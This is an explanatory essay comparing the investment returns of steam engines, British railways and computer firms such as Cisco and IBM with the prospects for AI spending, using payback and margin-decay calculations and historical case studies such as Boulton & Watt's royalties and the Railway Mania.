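# Do the returns on steam power, railways and computers offer a guide to the returns on AI investment?

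## What counts as a return, who earns it and when an investment breaks even

Companies are spending very large sums on artificial intelligence (AI) research, specialised chips and data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American AI investment will average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the US railroad boom took. Nobody yet knows whether the profits will repay the investment. Langer (2025), in *Deutsche Bank*, excerpts a text from the bank that called the possibility of an AI bubble "the top question on the mind of investors".

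Discussions of the returns on AI investment usually start from history. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) lists the railroad, electric power, the car, the personal computer and the internet as the technologies enthusiasts compare with AI. KLCC's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (November 2026), an American public-radio item, raised the comparison with the railroad boom and the financial crisis that followed it.

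Economists justify such comparisons with the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among its examples. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks AI probably belongs with them. Railways are a less obvious example, since one can treat them as an application of steam. They belong in the comparison because, like AI, they needed an enormous physical network before they could earn most of their revenue.

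General-purpose technologies tend to pay off late. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Kishtainy reports Crafts's finding that steam's gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it made up a small part of the British economy. A Federal Reserve (2026) note describes heavy investment before measurable productivity gains as characteristic of these technologies. Weak early productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that AI won't raise productivity later, but investors still have to wait for their returns and may face new competitors in the meantime.

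*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of some 200 technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, and that in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. That fall measures the loss to people who bought at the peak. It doesn't show what the earliest shareholders earned, whether the factories and networks made money, or how much their customers gained.

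### Users, builders, developers, shareholders and customers

A technology can enrich some people and ruin others, so it matters whose return is being measured. A user is a firm that applies the technology in its own business, such as a mine with a steam engine or a bank with a computer. A builder finances and owns the infrastructure, such as a railway or a data centre. A developer creates AI models and sells access to them. Shareholders own part of any of these firms, and may have bought their shares from earlier shareholders for far more than the firm raised by issuing them. Customers buy what the firms sell. They invest no capital but can still get most of the benefit, through lower prices or better goods.

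A single company may fill several of these roles. Alphabet, for example, builds data centres, develops the Gemini models and uses AI in its own search engine. But Van Nieuwerburgh describes how leases, joint ventures and private loans increasingly separate the firms that use computing capacity from the investors who own the buildings and, in some deals, the chips. A lender to such a project receives fixed interest if all goes well and shares in the loss if the tenant leaves, so AI's success affects the lender's return differently from that of a shareholder in the tenant.

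EconoFact separates two ways in which a boom can disappoint. In the first, the technology delivers less than people hoped, or delivers it much later. In the second, a "profitability bust", the economic gains are real but investors cannot capture enough of them as company profit to justify what they spent. Firms that apply AI well could then prosper while the makers of AI software and infrastructure shrink and merge. There are therefore three separate questions: whether a technology is useful, whether the firms that paid for it profit, and whether the people who bought shares in those firms profit.

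### Private and social return

The private return is the yearly gain to investors, as a percentage of what they invested. The social return is the yearly gain to everyone, including customers, as a percentage of the same investment.

Suppose a company builds a machine for 100 and rents it to a factory for 40 a year. The machine saves the factory 70 a year compared with the old method. Ignoring wear and running costs, the owner's private return is 40 percent a year. The factory keeps the other 30, so the social return is 70 percent. If a rival then offers an identical machine and the rent drops to 15, the owner's return falls to 15 percent and the factory's gain rises to 55, but the social return on the original machine is still 70 percent. Competition has moved 25 a year from the owner to the factory. If other factories install the same machine and compete on price, much of that will pass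 to the people who buy the factory's goods.

A machine's owner can also lose profit when a better machine makes it obsolete, even if no rival offers an identical one. If someone invents a machine that saves 120 a year, the old one may earn little, because the factory now compares it with the new machine instead of the old method.

The social return can also be lower than the private one. A firm that uses a machine only to take sales from a competitor gains profit that the competitor loses. Workers can lose too. Kishtainy describes the hand-loom weavers of nineteenth-century Manchester, many of whom survived on collapsing wages after weaving machines took over their trade. Economists have to subtract such losses to calculate the full social return, which is one reason they find it much harder to measure than a company's profit.

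### Gross margin and operating profit

Company accounts contain several kinds of profit, and a business can look strong on one and weak on another. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product. Operating profit is revenue minus all running costs, including research, staff and marketing, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments.

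The accounts of Cisco (2026), an American maker of networking equipment, show the difference. In the fiscal year that ended in July 2026, it had revenue of $63.3 billion. Making its products and providing its services cost $22.5 billion, which left $40.9 billion, a gross margin of 64.5 percent. Cisco then spent $9.6 billion on research and development, $11.6 billion on sales and marketing, and $4.4 billion on administration, restructuring and other operating costs. This left an operating profit of $15.4 billion, or 24.3 percent of revenue.

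A high gross margin means that selling one more unit is profitable, but the firm as a whole makes a profit only if its gross profit exceeds all its other costs, including research. A firm with Cisco's gross margin and twice its research budget would have earned far less. A young firm that spends more on research than it collects in gross profit makes an operating loss, however little it costs to supply each customer.

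Companies also publish adjusted figures. Cisco's adjusted operating profit for the same year was $22.0 billion, which leaves out the shares it gives employees as pay, among other things. Those shares are a real cost to shareholders, because each new share reduces the fraction of the company they own. When comparing profits, it helps to check which costs each figure leaves out.

### Profitable companies and losing shareholders

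A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its buyer's return depends on the price paid as well as on those profits. The usual measure of that price is the price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. If the ratio is 20 and profits stay constant, the company takes 20 years to earn the price of the share. Buyers accept a high ratio because they expect profits to grow. If profits grow, but by less than buyers expected, they can lose money even on a successful company.

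Cisco is the best-known case. Its equipment carried the internet traffic of the late 1990s, and in March 2000 it briefly became the most valuable company in the world, with a market value above $500 billion (Estrada 2026, *‘Critical infrastructure for the AI era’*). By October 2002 that value had fallen to around $60 billion. The business recovered quickly, and by fiscal 2003 it was earning more than in fiscal 2000, the year its market value peaked. Cisco's *2004 Annual Report to Shareholders* records net income (profit after interest and tax) of $2.7 billion in fiscal 2000, a loss of $1.0 billion in 2001, and then net income of $1.9 billion, $3.6 billion and $4.4 billion in the next three years.

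Cisco's share price took until December 2025 to pass its dot-com record. It closed at $80.25 that month, just above the $80.06 reached on 27 March 2000 (Parameter, 2025). The shares had lost about 90 percent of their value after the bubble burst (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025).

Cisco's profit per share had risen more than sixfold, from $0.39 in fiscal 2000 to $2.56 in fiscal 2025. At its record in 2000 the share cost about 205 times that year's profit per share, compared with about 31 times the latest year's in December 2025. This ratio fell by almost the same factor as profit per share rose, so the share price ended up close to its 2000 record. The danger was already visible in August 2000, when CNNMoney's *Cisco beats Street* (2000) put the price at 128 times adjusted yearly earnings and noted that investors considered this very high for a company of Cisco's size.

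The price comparison leaves out Cisco's dividends, so a shareholder who held on was in profit somewhat before 2025. It also leaves out inflation, which makes the break-even date later.

Overpaying for growth can lower an investor's return without causing a loss. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel compared IBM, the leading computer maker of its time, with Standard Oil of New Jersey from 1950 to 2003. IBM's revenue, dividends and earnings per share grew faster. Yet Knowledge at Wharton gives average yearly returns, with dividends reinvested, of 13.83 percent for IBM's shareholders and 14.42 percent for Standard Oil's. IBM's shares cost an average of 26.76 times earnings and Standard Oil's 12.97 times, so Standard Oil's shareholders could buy many more shares with each dividend. Siegel calls paying too much for expected growth the "growth trap".

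IBM's shareholders did very well by any ordinary standard, and they had the luck or skill to choose a computer maker that survived. But because they paid a high price for their shares, they missed the extra return one might expect from owning the faster-growing firm.

### The break-even rule

A separate calculation shows whether the business itself repays its investors. It starts with three numbers: the outlay *I*, the initial yearly profit *P*, and the margin decay *d*, which is the rate at which that profit shrinks as competitors arrive or the equipment becomes outdated. Payback time is the time until cumulative profit equals the outlay.

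If profit never shrinks, payback takes *I*/*P* years. If it shrinks continuously at rate *d*, the profit rate after *t* years is *P*e^(−*dt*), where e is the constant 2.718 on which continuous growth and decline rest. Adding up the profit from the start to year *T* gives:

cumulative profit = (*P*/*d*) × (1 − e^(−*dT*))

The term in the second bracket starts at zero and creeps towards one without reaching it. Total profit can therefore never exceed *P*/*d*, however long the investor waits. Setting cumulative profit equal to *I* and solving for *T* gives the payback time:

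*T* = −ln(1 − *dI*/*P*) / *d*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is defined only for positive numbers. So the formula has an answer only when *dI*/*P* is below one, which means the first year's rate of profit, *P*/*I*, must be higher than the rate of decay, *d*. Halving the outlay, doubling the early profit or halving the rate of decay would each halve *dI*/*P*.

The payback calculation counts a dollar in ten years as equal to a dollar today. An investor who could earn a rate *r* elsewhere discounts later profits at that rate, which makes the whole stream worth *P*/(*d* + *r*) at the outset. The investment is worth making if this exceeds *I*. Setting the two equal and solving for *r* gives the private return over the life of the investment, *P*/*I* − *d*, which is the early rate of profit minus the rate of decay.

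Take an outlay of 100 and an early profit of 40 a year:

| Decay per year | Most it can ever earn | Payback time | Value when discounted at 10% | Private return per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 2.5 years | 400 | 40% |
| 10% | 400 | 2.9 years | 200 | 30% |
| 20% | 200 | 3.5 years | 133 | 20% |
| 30% | 133 | 4.6 years | 100 | 10% |
| 40% | 100 | never | 80 | 0% |
| 50% | 80 | never | 67 | −10% |

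With no decay, the investment pays back in 2.5 years. At 30 percent decay, it takes about 4.6 years, and the return is only just enough for an investor who wants 10 percent a year. At 50 percent, the investment never pays back, even though it earns a profit every year. First-year earnings are 40 in every row, so the first year's accounts alone can't distinguish these cases.

Growing sales offset the decay. If the profit on each unit sold shrinks by 50 percent a year while the number of units grows by 30 percent, total profit shrinks by 20 percent a year, and payback takes 3.5 years. If sales grow faster than unit profit shrinks, *d* turns negative, payback comes sooner than *I*/*P*, and the limit on total profit disappears for as long as the growth lasts. But growth often requires spending on more machines or more track, which is part of the outlay.

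The same reasoning applies to a share, with its price in place of *I*. If a share costs 128 times earnings, the first year's profit is 0.8 percent of the price. Even if shareholders received all the profit, a buyer who wanted a return of 10 percent a year would need profits to grow by about 9 percent a year forever, and would take about 28 years to recover the price.

In practice, equipment wears out or goes out of use, which ends its profit early. At 30 percent decay, a machine that lasts four years earns back only 93 of the 100 it cost, so it fails to pay back unless its owner can sell it for at least 7. A delay between spending and first revenue, common with anything that takes years to build, adds directly to the payback time. Accountants deduct part of an asset's cost from profit each year as depreciation, and *P* has to be the profit before that deduction, or the machine's cost is counted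 twice. Profit also rarely decays as smoothly as it does in the formula. A patent can protect a profit for years and then expire, and a rival's new product can remove half of it in a month.

Steam engines, railways, computers and AI models differ in all four quantities that determine whether and when an investment breaks even: the outlay, the early profit, how fast that profit declines and how long the asset lasts. The rate of decline is the hardest to predict because it depends on competitors that may not yet exist.

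## Steam engines: how users and patent holders divided the fuel saving

Steam engines were first widely used to pump water out of mines. Thomas Newcomen developed the first successful type in the early 1710s. His engine let steam into a cylinder below a piston, then sprayed in cold water to condense the steam. This left a partial vacuum, so air pressure pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam connected to the piston drove the pump. But the spray also cooled the cylinder, so the engine burned a great deal of coal reheating it at every stroke.

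Coal mines could bear that waste because their fuel was cheap. The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, had just as much water to pump, but they shipped their coal from Swansea in Wales and paid duty on it. In 1741 the government agreed to refund the duty on coal for mine engines, and Cornish mines had installed about 60 Newcomen engines by 1775. Even then, the price of coal often made the engines unprofitable to run, according to O'Sullivan's *Power & Profit* (2021).

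The same pattern held across Britain. In *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann compared the number of steam engines installed in each British county between 1775 and 1800. After allowing for differences in industry, coal output and population, they found that each extra shilling in the price of coal was associated with about 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines in a county.

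Until 1733, a syndicate controlled the patent covering Newcomen engines and charged users up to £350 a year for the right to run one, on top of what they paid for coal. Nuvolari and his co-authors count 97 Newcomen engines built up to that year, or roughly four a year, and 442 in the next four decades, or roughly eleven a year. Historians have generally blamed the royalties for the slow start, though people who knew how to build an engine were also scarce at first.

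### Watt's condenser and the one-third royalty

In the late 1760s James Watt removed much of the waste by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot from one stroke to the next. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports that the engineer John Smeaton put the coal consumption of Watt's engine at 8.8 pounds per horsepower-hour (one horsepower of work kept up for an hour), exactly half that of Smeaton's own best Newcomen engine. Cornish Mining WHS's *Engines and Steam Technologies* puts the saving over the old Newcomen engines at around 75 percent. The the size of a customer's saving therefore depended on which older engine was used for comparison, and Watt's income came to depend on that choice.

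Watt patented the condenser in 1769. His business partner Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer of metal goods, lobbied for an extension, and in 1775 an Act of Parliament extended the patent to 1800. The firm of Boulton & Watt began that year and was due to run until the patent expired.

In its early decades the firm made most of its money from licences. The customer paid for the materials and labour to build the engine. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour* puts this at £2,000 for an early engine at Bloomfield Colliery in Staffordshire. The partners supplied drawings, advice and a few precisely made parts, such as valves. In return they asked for a third of what the customer saved on coal compared with a "common" Newcomen-type engine doing the same pumping. The customer could pay this royalty yearly or half-yearly for 25 years, or buy it out at once for ten years' worth.

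The Hopkin Thomas Project attributes the arrangement to the partners' lack of capital, which meant they couldn't afford a large works or big stocks of material. The arrangement also relieved customers of some risk, because they owed no royalty when the engine saved no fuel or wasn't running.

The Chasewater copper mine, one of the first Cornish customers, shows how the partners calculated the saving. In 1777 they expected the new engine to raise 1,200 gallons of water a minute from a depth of 104 yards and to burn 2.5 weys of coal a day (the wey was a bulk measure). They estimated that two old engines would burn 6.5 weys to do the same work. At £2.575 a wey, the saving came to £10.30 a day, or £3,090 over a year of 300 working days. The partners' third would be £1,030, and the mine would keep £2,060.

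A mine could measure the coal its new engine burned, but Watt had to estimate what a Newcomen engine would have burned in its place. For the Hallamanin mine, according to *Engine Dues*, he started from the coal consumption of three Newcomen engines at another mine, Poldice. He adjusted it for cylinder size, speed and load to estimate what a Newcomen engine equal to the new one would need in 30 days. A counter on the new engine recorded its strokes, so he could scale the estimate to the pumping actually done.

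### When a new engine paid

Suppose a mine spends £3,000 a year on coal, and a Watt engine cuts this to £1,000. Of the £2,000 saved, Boulton & Watt take £667 and the mine keeps £1,333. If changing engines costs an extra £2,000, the mine recovers it in 18 months. Its private return is 67 percent a year for as long as the engine and the mine keep operating. With the patent holders' share included, the return is 100 percent a year.

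The saving rises and falls with the price of coal, but the outlay stays the same. This table repeats the calculation for mines that need the same amount of coal but pay less for it:

| Coal price, compared with the first mine | Old coal bill | Yearly saving | Royalty | Mine keeps | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £3,000 | £2,000 | £667 | £1,333 | 1.5 years |
| 50% | £1,500 | £1,000 | £333 | £667 | 3 years |
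| 25% | £750 | £500 | £167 | £333 | 6 years |
| 10% | £300 | £200 | £67 | £133 | 15 years |

Fifteen years was plainly too long for most mines to wait for their money back, and six probably was too. William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, published in 1844, records that people generally valued Cornish mines at only three or four times their yearly profit. An owner who wanted the £2,000 back within four years had to keep £500 of the fuel saving each year, which required a coal price of at least 37.5 percent of the first mine's. Without the royalty, 25 percent would have been enough, so the royalty alone made the new engine a bad investment for a mine whose coal price lay between those two levels.

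The short life of mines also explains why few mine owners in Cornwall chose the buyout. In the example, the owner would have paid £6,667 in advance, even though the mine might close in four years.

All this applies to a mine that already had a working engine. Boulton told customers that one of his engines cost about as much to build as a common engine of equal power. If so, a mine buying its first engine would have spent almost nothing extra to build Watt's, which would have been the better buy at nearly any coal price. Yet Nuvolari and colleagues count 616 Newcomen engines built between 1775 and 1800, against 479 by Boulton & Watt. Newcomen's design was simple and reliable, local craftsmen could build it, and where coal was cheap, a buyer who chose it gave up little in fuel savings.

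Watt's engine sold over a wider area than Newcomen's, including parts of south-east England that had almost no Newcomen engines. It also spread faster, taking 18 years in the average county to go from 10 to 90 percent of its estimated final number, compared with 68 years for Newcomen's. Expensive coal still discouraged people from using steam. A county with high coal prices had about 3.6 fewer Watt engines than a similar county with low prices, and 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines.

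### Why mine owners resisted the royalty

The Cornish mine owners objected to the royalty almost as soon as their engines started work. Few of them understood Watt's tables. In 1782 Boulton told Watt that the firm was accused of having "cheated, deceived and abused the County". Watt had admitted to Smeaton in 1778 that the partners, in their own interest, left Smeaton's improved Newcomen engines out of the fuel comparison. In the worked example, the royalty would have halved to £333 if the old engine had burned only twice as much fuel as the new one.

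O'Sullivan disputes some historians' view that the royalty was fair because a mine paid it only while the engine was running. At Poldice in 1785 and 1786, the tables were based on a common engine that would have burned several times as much coal as the new one. Buying that much coal would have caused enormous losses and shut the mine down. The royalty, one third of the imaginary saving in coal, came to between 80 and 100 percent of what the mine spent on coal for the new engine.

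Her objection changes the payback calculation. Suppose the mine in the example earns £2,500 a year before paying for coal. With the old engine and its £3,000 coal bill, it would close and earn nothing. The new engine adds £1,500 a year before the royalty and £833 after it, so payback takes 2.4 years instead of 1.5. If the price of copper then falls and the mine earns only £1,600 before coal, it owes £1,667 for coal and royalty together and loses money by staying open, even though the tables still show a saving of £2,000.

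Some of the benefit of steam pumping went to people who bought copper, as the price dropped to about £70 a ton in the early 1780s. O'Sullivan calculates that British mines produced 76 percent more copper in 1786 than in 1777. Part of the increase came from Cornish mines that Watt's engines had made it possible to deepen, and part from surface mines on the Welsh island of Anglesey, which needed no steam engines to reach their ore. Demand was also weaker than expected, because the government restricted exports during the American war and the navy suspended the copper sheathing of its ships for a time in 1782 after several sank. Thomas Williams, who ran the Anglesey mines, told Boulton in 1781 that he could sell copper at £50 a ton without a loss, while the Cornish needed £80.

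In 1785 Boulton tried to rescue his customers by helping to set up the Cornish Metal Company, a cartel that was to buy all of Cornwall's ore and keep the price high. The high price encouraged the mines to produce more, and unsold copper piled up. By 1787 every major Cornish mine except one was making large losses, and owners began to stop their engines. In October that year some 400 miners marched on the town of Truro to protest against the stoppages.

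The partners made concessions on the royalty one mine at a time. Poldice's owners persuaded them to accept a fixed yearly sum, which rose from £1,500 to £2,000 during 1785 as a third engine came into use. Boulton also considered tying the royalty to each mine's profit, but worried that owners would hide their profits, and nothing came of it. Other owners threatened to buy from the Hornblowers, a family of engineers whose rival engine, the partners claimed, infringed Watt's patent.

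It is hard to establish how much the mines earned from their engines in the end. Profit records for individual users are scarce, and the cost book, the standard form of mine account in Cornwall, combined building and running costs. Historians often have to use the coal saved as a substitute for the user's return. The Poldice figures show that the coal saved can greatly overstate that return, at least for a mine that couldn't have operated with the older engine.

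### How the patent holders fared

Boulton had agreed to provide all the firm's capital but struggled to find it. He had to sell an estate that was part of the £28,000 his wife had brought him. He borrowed from friends and a London bank, and took money from his hardware business, which had lost £11,000 in 18 years. He also raised £7,000 by mortgaging the engine royalties, according to Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*. Watt, who received £330 a year until the engines began to pay, begged to be released from his personal liability for the debts. At the end of 1781 the engine firm had to take money from the hardware business to pay its workmen.

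The royalties came in slowly because many engines stood idle. The Hopkin Thomas Project puts the partners' net income from the engines built by the end of 1782 at £3,724, less than 40% of the £9,878 that would have been due if all of them had been working.

The partnership's finances then improved quickly. By May 1783 Boulton had repaid £10,000 to the bank, and he settled with it in 1784. Watt gave up his £330 allowance in 1785, and two years later the firm credited him with £4,000. The partnership had been short of cash for about eight years, and the settlement with the bank came 15 years after the patent. These figures don't show exactly when total profit overtook total outlay, but it was probably not before the mid-1780s, about when the patent would have expired if Parliament hadn't extended it.

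Most of the profit in those decades came from Cornwall. The royalty on a single large pumping engine there could be hundreds of pounds a year, while Watt calculated in 1782 that an engine to drive one particular mill would bring in no more than £20. In 1784 Boulton predicted £12,000 a year from the county, but royalties there peaked at £9,241 in 1786 and then declined fairly steadily. In the 1790s the partners had to sue some of the mine owners for payment.

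The peak came 14 years before the patent ended. The patent protected Boulton & Watt from competitors, but their income still depended on customers who sold copper at falling prices. In terms of the break-even rule, their profit began to decay while they still had a legal monopoly.

### After the patent expired

From 1800 anyone could build an engine with a separate condenser, and many people knew how. Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, found that little more than a dozen engineers put up engines before 1775, and at least 60 did in the last quarter of the century. New workshops opened and competed mainly on price, but their engines didn't perform as well as Boulton & Watt's. Boulton & Watt kept up its prices for many years while its orders grew. The royalty ended with the patent, but the firm's reputation still allowed it to charge more than its rivals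 for the engine itself.

Steam engines became much more fuel-efficient. In 1798, during one of the patent lawsuits, two investigators tested the engines in Cornwall and found that a bushel of coal raised an average of about 17 million pounds of water by one foot, according to Grace's Guide. The best Cornish engines passed 40 million in the 1810s and 80 million by the late 1820s. Comparing an average with the best exaggerates the gain, but Merchants and Mechanics also reports a large fall in coal consumption, from 8.8 pounds per horsepower-hour in Watt's early engine to 3.5 by the mid-1830s. High-pressure steam contributed, as did a monthly report, begun in 1811, in which Cornish mine owners published the performance of their engines so that engineers could copy the best.

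Kitsikopoulos compared fuel consumption in working engines with what experts of the time considered ideal. He found no consistent improvement during the first 25 years of either Newcomen's or Watt's design. He attributes the steady progress that came afterwards to learning by doing. His finding is also compatible with the view that the patents held progress back, because both expired roughly 25 years after the engines appeared, in 1733 and 1800.

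Steam power became cheaper too, though more slowly than its fuel efficiency improved. In *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, Kitsikopoulos adds up interest, depreciation, repairs, wages and fuel. A Boulton & Watt engine of the early nineteenth century cost its user about £24 to £25 per horsepower a year, and a similar engine from the rival firm Fenton, Murray & Wood cost slightly less. By the 1840s compound engines, which expanded the steam in two cylinders in turn, had cut this to a little under £15, a fall of about 40 percent in four decades, or a little over 1 percent a year.

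Even then, water wheels were cheaper. Kitsikopoulos (2023) notes in *The Cost of Alternative Power Sources in the Late Eighteenth Century* that Newcomen's engine had been cheaper than horses but more expensive than water or wind. Water remained the cheapest source of power throughout the nineteenth century, but a water wheel needs a suitable stream, and the best sites were limited. As compound engines made the difference in cost trivial, factories increasingly chose steam, which they could install wherever they could get coal.

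Steam's long competition with water power helps to explain why its gains for the national economy came only after 1830. A mill that replaces a water wheel with an engine that costs as much to run gains a better location but little productivity. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimated that steam's effect on British growth peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Researchers still disagree about how far steam had spread by then. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, reassesses statistical work which concluded that very few industries apart from cotton and mining had adopted it even by 1870.

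Crafts found that steam reached its potential only with the high-pressure engines that came into use after 1850. High-pressure steam also made engines compact enough to pull trains. But Watt had kept to low pressure, and his patent had expired half a century before 1850.

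## British railways: high early dividends, rapid building and lower returns

Railways used the high-pressure engine for land transport and needed far more capital than a mine's pump. Their promoters had to raise the money years before the first train ran. In November 1818 Edward Pease, a businessman, told a public meeting in Darlington, in north-east England, that a railway from the inland coal pits to Stockton would return 5 percent a year. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825. It paid 5 percent, and the dividend had reached 8 percent by the time Pease retired in 1832, according to *Stockton & Darlington Railway*. The earliest backers waited about seven years for a working line and up to fourteen for the higher dividend.

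The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first modern passenger line, did better. Its promoters launched it in 1824, Parliament authorised it in 1826, and it opened in 1830. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, found that it paid dividends of between 9 and 10 percent of par value every year from 1835. Par value is the amount shareholders had paid the company for each share. At that rate, dividends alone repay the amount in ten or eleven years, and the owner still has the share. British government bonds yielded about 3 percent in the early 1840s.

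Such returns attracted imitators. In the mid-1830s Parliament authorised 59 new railways with £36.4 million of capital. Among companies that paid dividends, the average was above 6 percent for almost all of the 1830s. Most of the newer lines started paying only around 1840, and they brought the average down to 4.4 percent by the start of 1843. Investors at that time had a long record for only a handful of companies, the best known of which linked a major port with the centre of the cotton industry.

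### The promotion boom and the calls for cash

Good harvests, low interest rates and cheaper fares increased rail traffic after 1843. Over the next three years the ten largest railways increased their receipts by more than 40 percent but their track by only 25 percent, so they had more profit to distribute per share.

Promoters responded quickly, sending Parliament 63 applications for new railways in 1843, 199 in 1844 and another 562 by the end of 1845, according to *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012). *The Times* counted 1,263 projected lines in 1845, many of which never reached the application stage. The episode became known as the Railway Mania.

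A government Railway Board had tried to fit the proposals into a national network. Parliament ignored more than a third of the board's recommendations, and the government disbanded it in July 1845. Parliamentary committees then judged each line largely by itself, even where several would serve the same towns. In 1846 Parliament passed more than 260 railway Acts, which authorised more miles of line than the country had in operation. The result was wasteful, but Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planning would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because the planners would have shared the mistaken ideas of their time.

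Investors needed little cash to start. A subscriber to a new railway paid a 10 percent deposit and promised to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, when the company needed money for construction. The subscriber received a certificate that was easy to sell. But the original subscriber remained liable for all the company's debts until Parliament approved it, and for the calls if Parliament did.

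Part-paid shares magnified gains and losses. Suppose a subscriber had paid £2 on a share with a par value of £20. If investors expected the share to be worth £22 once fully paid, the part-paid share was worth about £4, because its holder still owed £18. A 10 percent premium on the fully paid share had doubled the subscriber's money. If the expected value then fell to £16, the part-paid share was worth less than nothing, because the holder still had to pay £18 for a share worth £16. Shares often rose as soon as they began trading, so the largest gains went to people who had subscribed earlier and sold before prices fell.

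The directors called in most of the money over the following years. Railway construction took up 5.7 percent of Britain's GDP in 1846, 6.7 percent in 1847 and 4.7 percent in 1848. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko 2008) puts the whole investment at £200 million, or about 40 percent of a year's GDP. The calls came during a downturn that began with potato blight and a poor harvest in 1845. A financial crisis in 1847 then ruined many merchants. Merchants had pledged about 31 percent of the capital for the new lines, so the crisis hit many of the investors who still owed money.

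### Why returns fell

The new track brought in much less revenue per mile than the old. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that the industry's yearly revenue per mile of line fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,080 in 1850. The average mile had cost about £35,000 to build in both years, so revenue fell from about 10 percent of construction cost to 6 percent, before the companies paid for fuel, wages and repairs.

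Returns fell partly because the early companies had taken the busiest routes, which left newcomers with fewer passengers and less freight. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, matched every station listed in Bradshaw's, the standard railway timetable, with census data. The median district with a station in 1843 had about 27,700 people. The median district that got its first station between 1843 and 1850 had about 20,700, and people in these newer districts lived further apart.

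Competition also reduced revenue. To measure competition, Campbell and Turner used an algorithm to find the shortest rail route between every pair of stations, then removed one stretch of track at a time and ran it again. A stretch had a monopoly on the journeys that used it if no other route existed. Otherwise, the extra distance passengers had to travel showed how much protection the owner still had. In 1843, 67 percent of the stretches had no alternative. By 1850, the share on the same lines had fallen to 18 percent. Where an alternative existed, the typical detour on those lines had shrunk from 22 percent of the journey to 9 percent.

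For example, in 1843 the London and South Western Railway had the only line from London to Southampton, a journey of 80 miles. By 1850 a passenger could instead take the Great Western to Basingstoke and the South Western for the last 32 miles, a route only about eight miles longer. The Great Western had to build only a short link to divert this traffic to its main line. Across the established companies, the average first-class fare fell from 2.6 to 2.2 pence a mile and the third-class fare from 1.2 to 0.9 pence.

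Many companies built lines that duplicated their own, so not all the new competition came from rivals. If only alternatives offered by other companies are counted, the share of routes with a monopoly fell much less, from 85 to 66 percent. Local travel also remained well protected from competition. In 1850, a passenger going less than ten miles would still have had to travel about ten times as far to use another line.

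Odlyzko reports that railway promoters typically promised to build a mile of line for about £20,000 and to collect £2,000 a year from it. Actual costs tended to be 50 to 100 percent higher, and most of the new lines seem to have earned between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile each year. Annual revenue would therefore have been about 2.5 to 5 percent of the construction cost, rather than the promised 10 percent.

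The East Anglian Railway, formed from three small lines that Parliament had approved in 1845, was one of the worst cases:

| | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 87 miles | 68 miles |
| Cost per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £1,070 | £687 (in 1855) |
| Yearly profit as a share of cost | 7.7% | about 2.4% |
| Payback time | 13 years | about 42 years |

The last two figures in the "actual" column are based on the assumption that running costs took 37 percent of revenue, as in the promoters' plan. On that assumption, the cost overrun alone would have lengthened payback from 13 to 27 years, and the revenue shortfall would have added another 15.

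### Building to keep rivals out

Established companies built many of the weak lines. *The Economist* suggested in 1848 that they had undertaken most of their extensions to keep competitors from building, and few on their merits. If a company left a district unserved, a competitor might build there and also take traffic from the company's main line. Some companies leased smaller ones by guaranteeing the smaller company's shareholders a fixed dividend, which the larger company had to pay even if the leased line earned less.

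Campbell and Turner compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. They estimated the average share of the 1843 companies' routes that would have been free of outside competition in 1850 under different policies. If these companies had neither merged nor built anything, and rivals had built the new lines instead, the share would have been 46 percent. Mergers alone would have raised it to 55 percent. The companies both merged and built new lines, and the share was 66 percent.

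Larger companies were also more profitable in 1850. In the sample, a railway with twice as much track earned a return on capital about 25 percent higher (4 percent instead of 3.2, for example). Campbell and Turner conclude that the managers responded sensibly to a bad situation. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The profit comparison covers only 17 companies, and some of the largest owned the original trunk lines, which would have been profitable whatever the company's size. The calculation of competition also assumes that someone would have built every new line even if the established companies had not.

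The expansion earned very little, whatever its merits as a defence. In 1849, a committee of inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway reported that the parts of the railway's network authorised before the boom yielded 7.0 percent, those authorised in 1845 yielded 0.6 percent, and those authorised in 1846 yielded less than 0.1 percent.

Among the companies whose accounts Campbell and Turner could use, the average return on capital of established railways fell from 4.7 percent in 1843 to 3.3 percent in 1850, when new railways earned 1.9 percent. An investment takes 30 years to pay back at 3.3 percent and more than 50 at 1.9 percent. The exact figures for 1850 are uncertain because they cover only 12 established companies and six new ones, but the dividend records of the whole industry show the same decline.

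### What a buyer at the peak had left

Campbell and Turner collected those records from the *Course of the Exchange*, the official price list of the London market, and divided all railway dividends by the total par value of the shares. Dividends rose from 4.7 percent of par in 1843 to 7.0 percent in 1847, then fell to 2.7 percent by the end of 1850. They recovered slowly in the 1850s but had not come near their 1847 peak again by 1870, when the data end.

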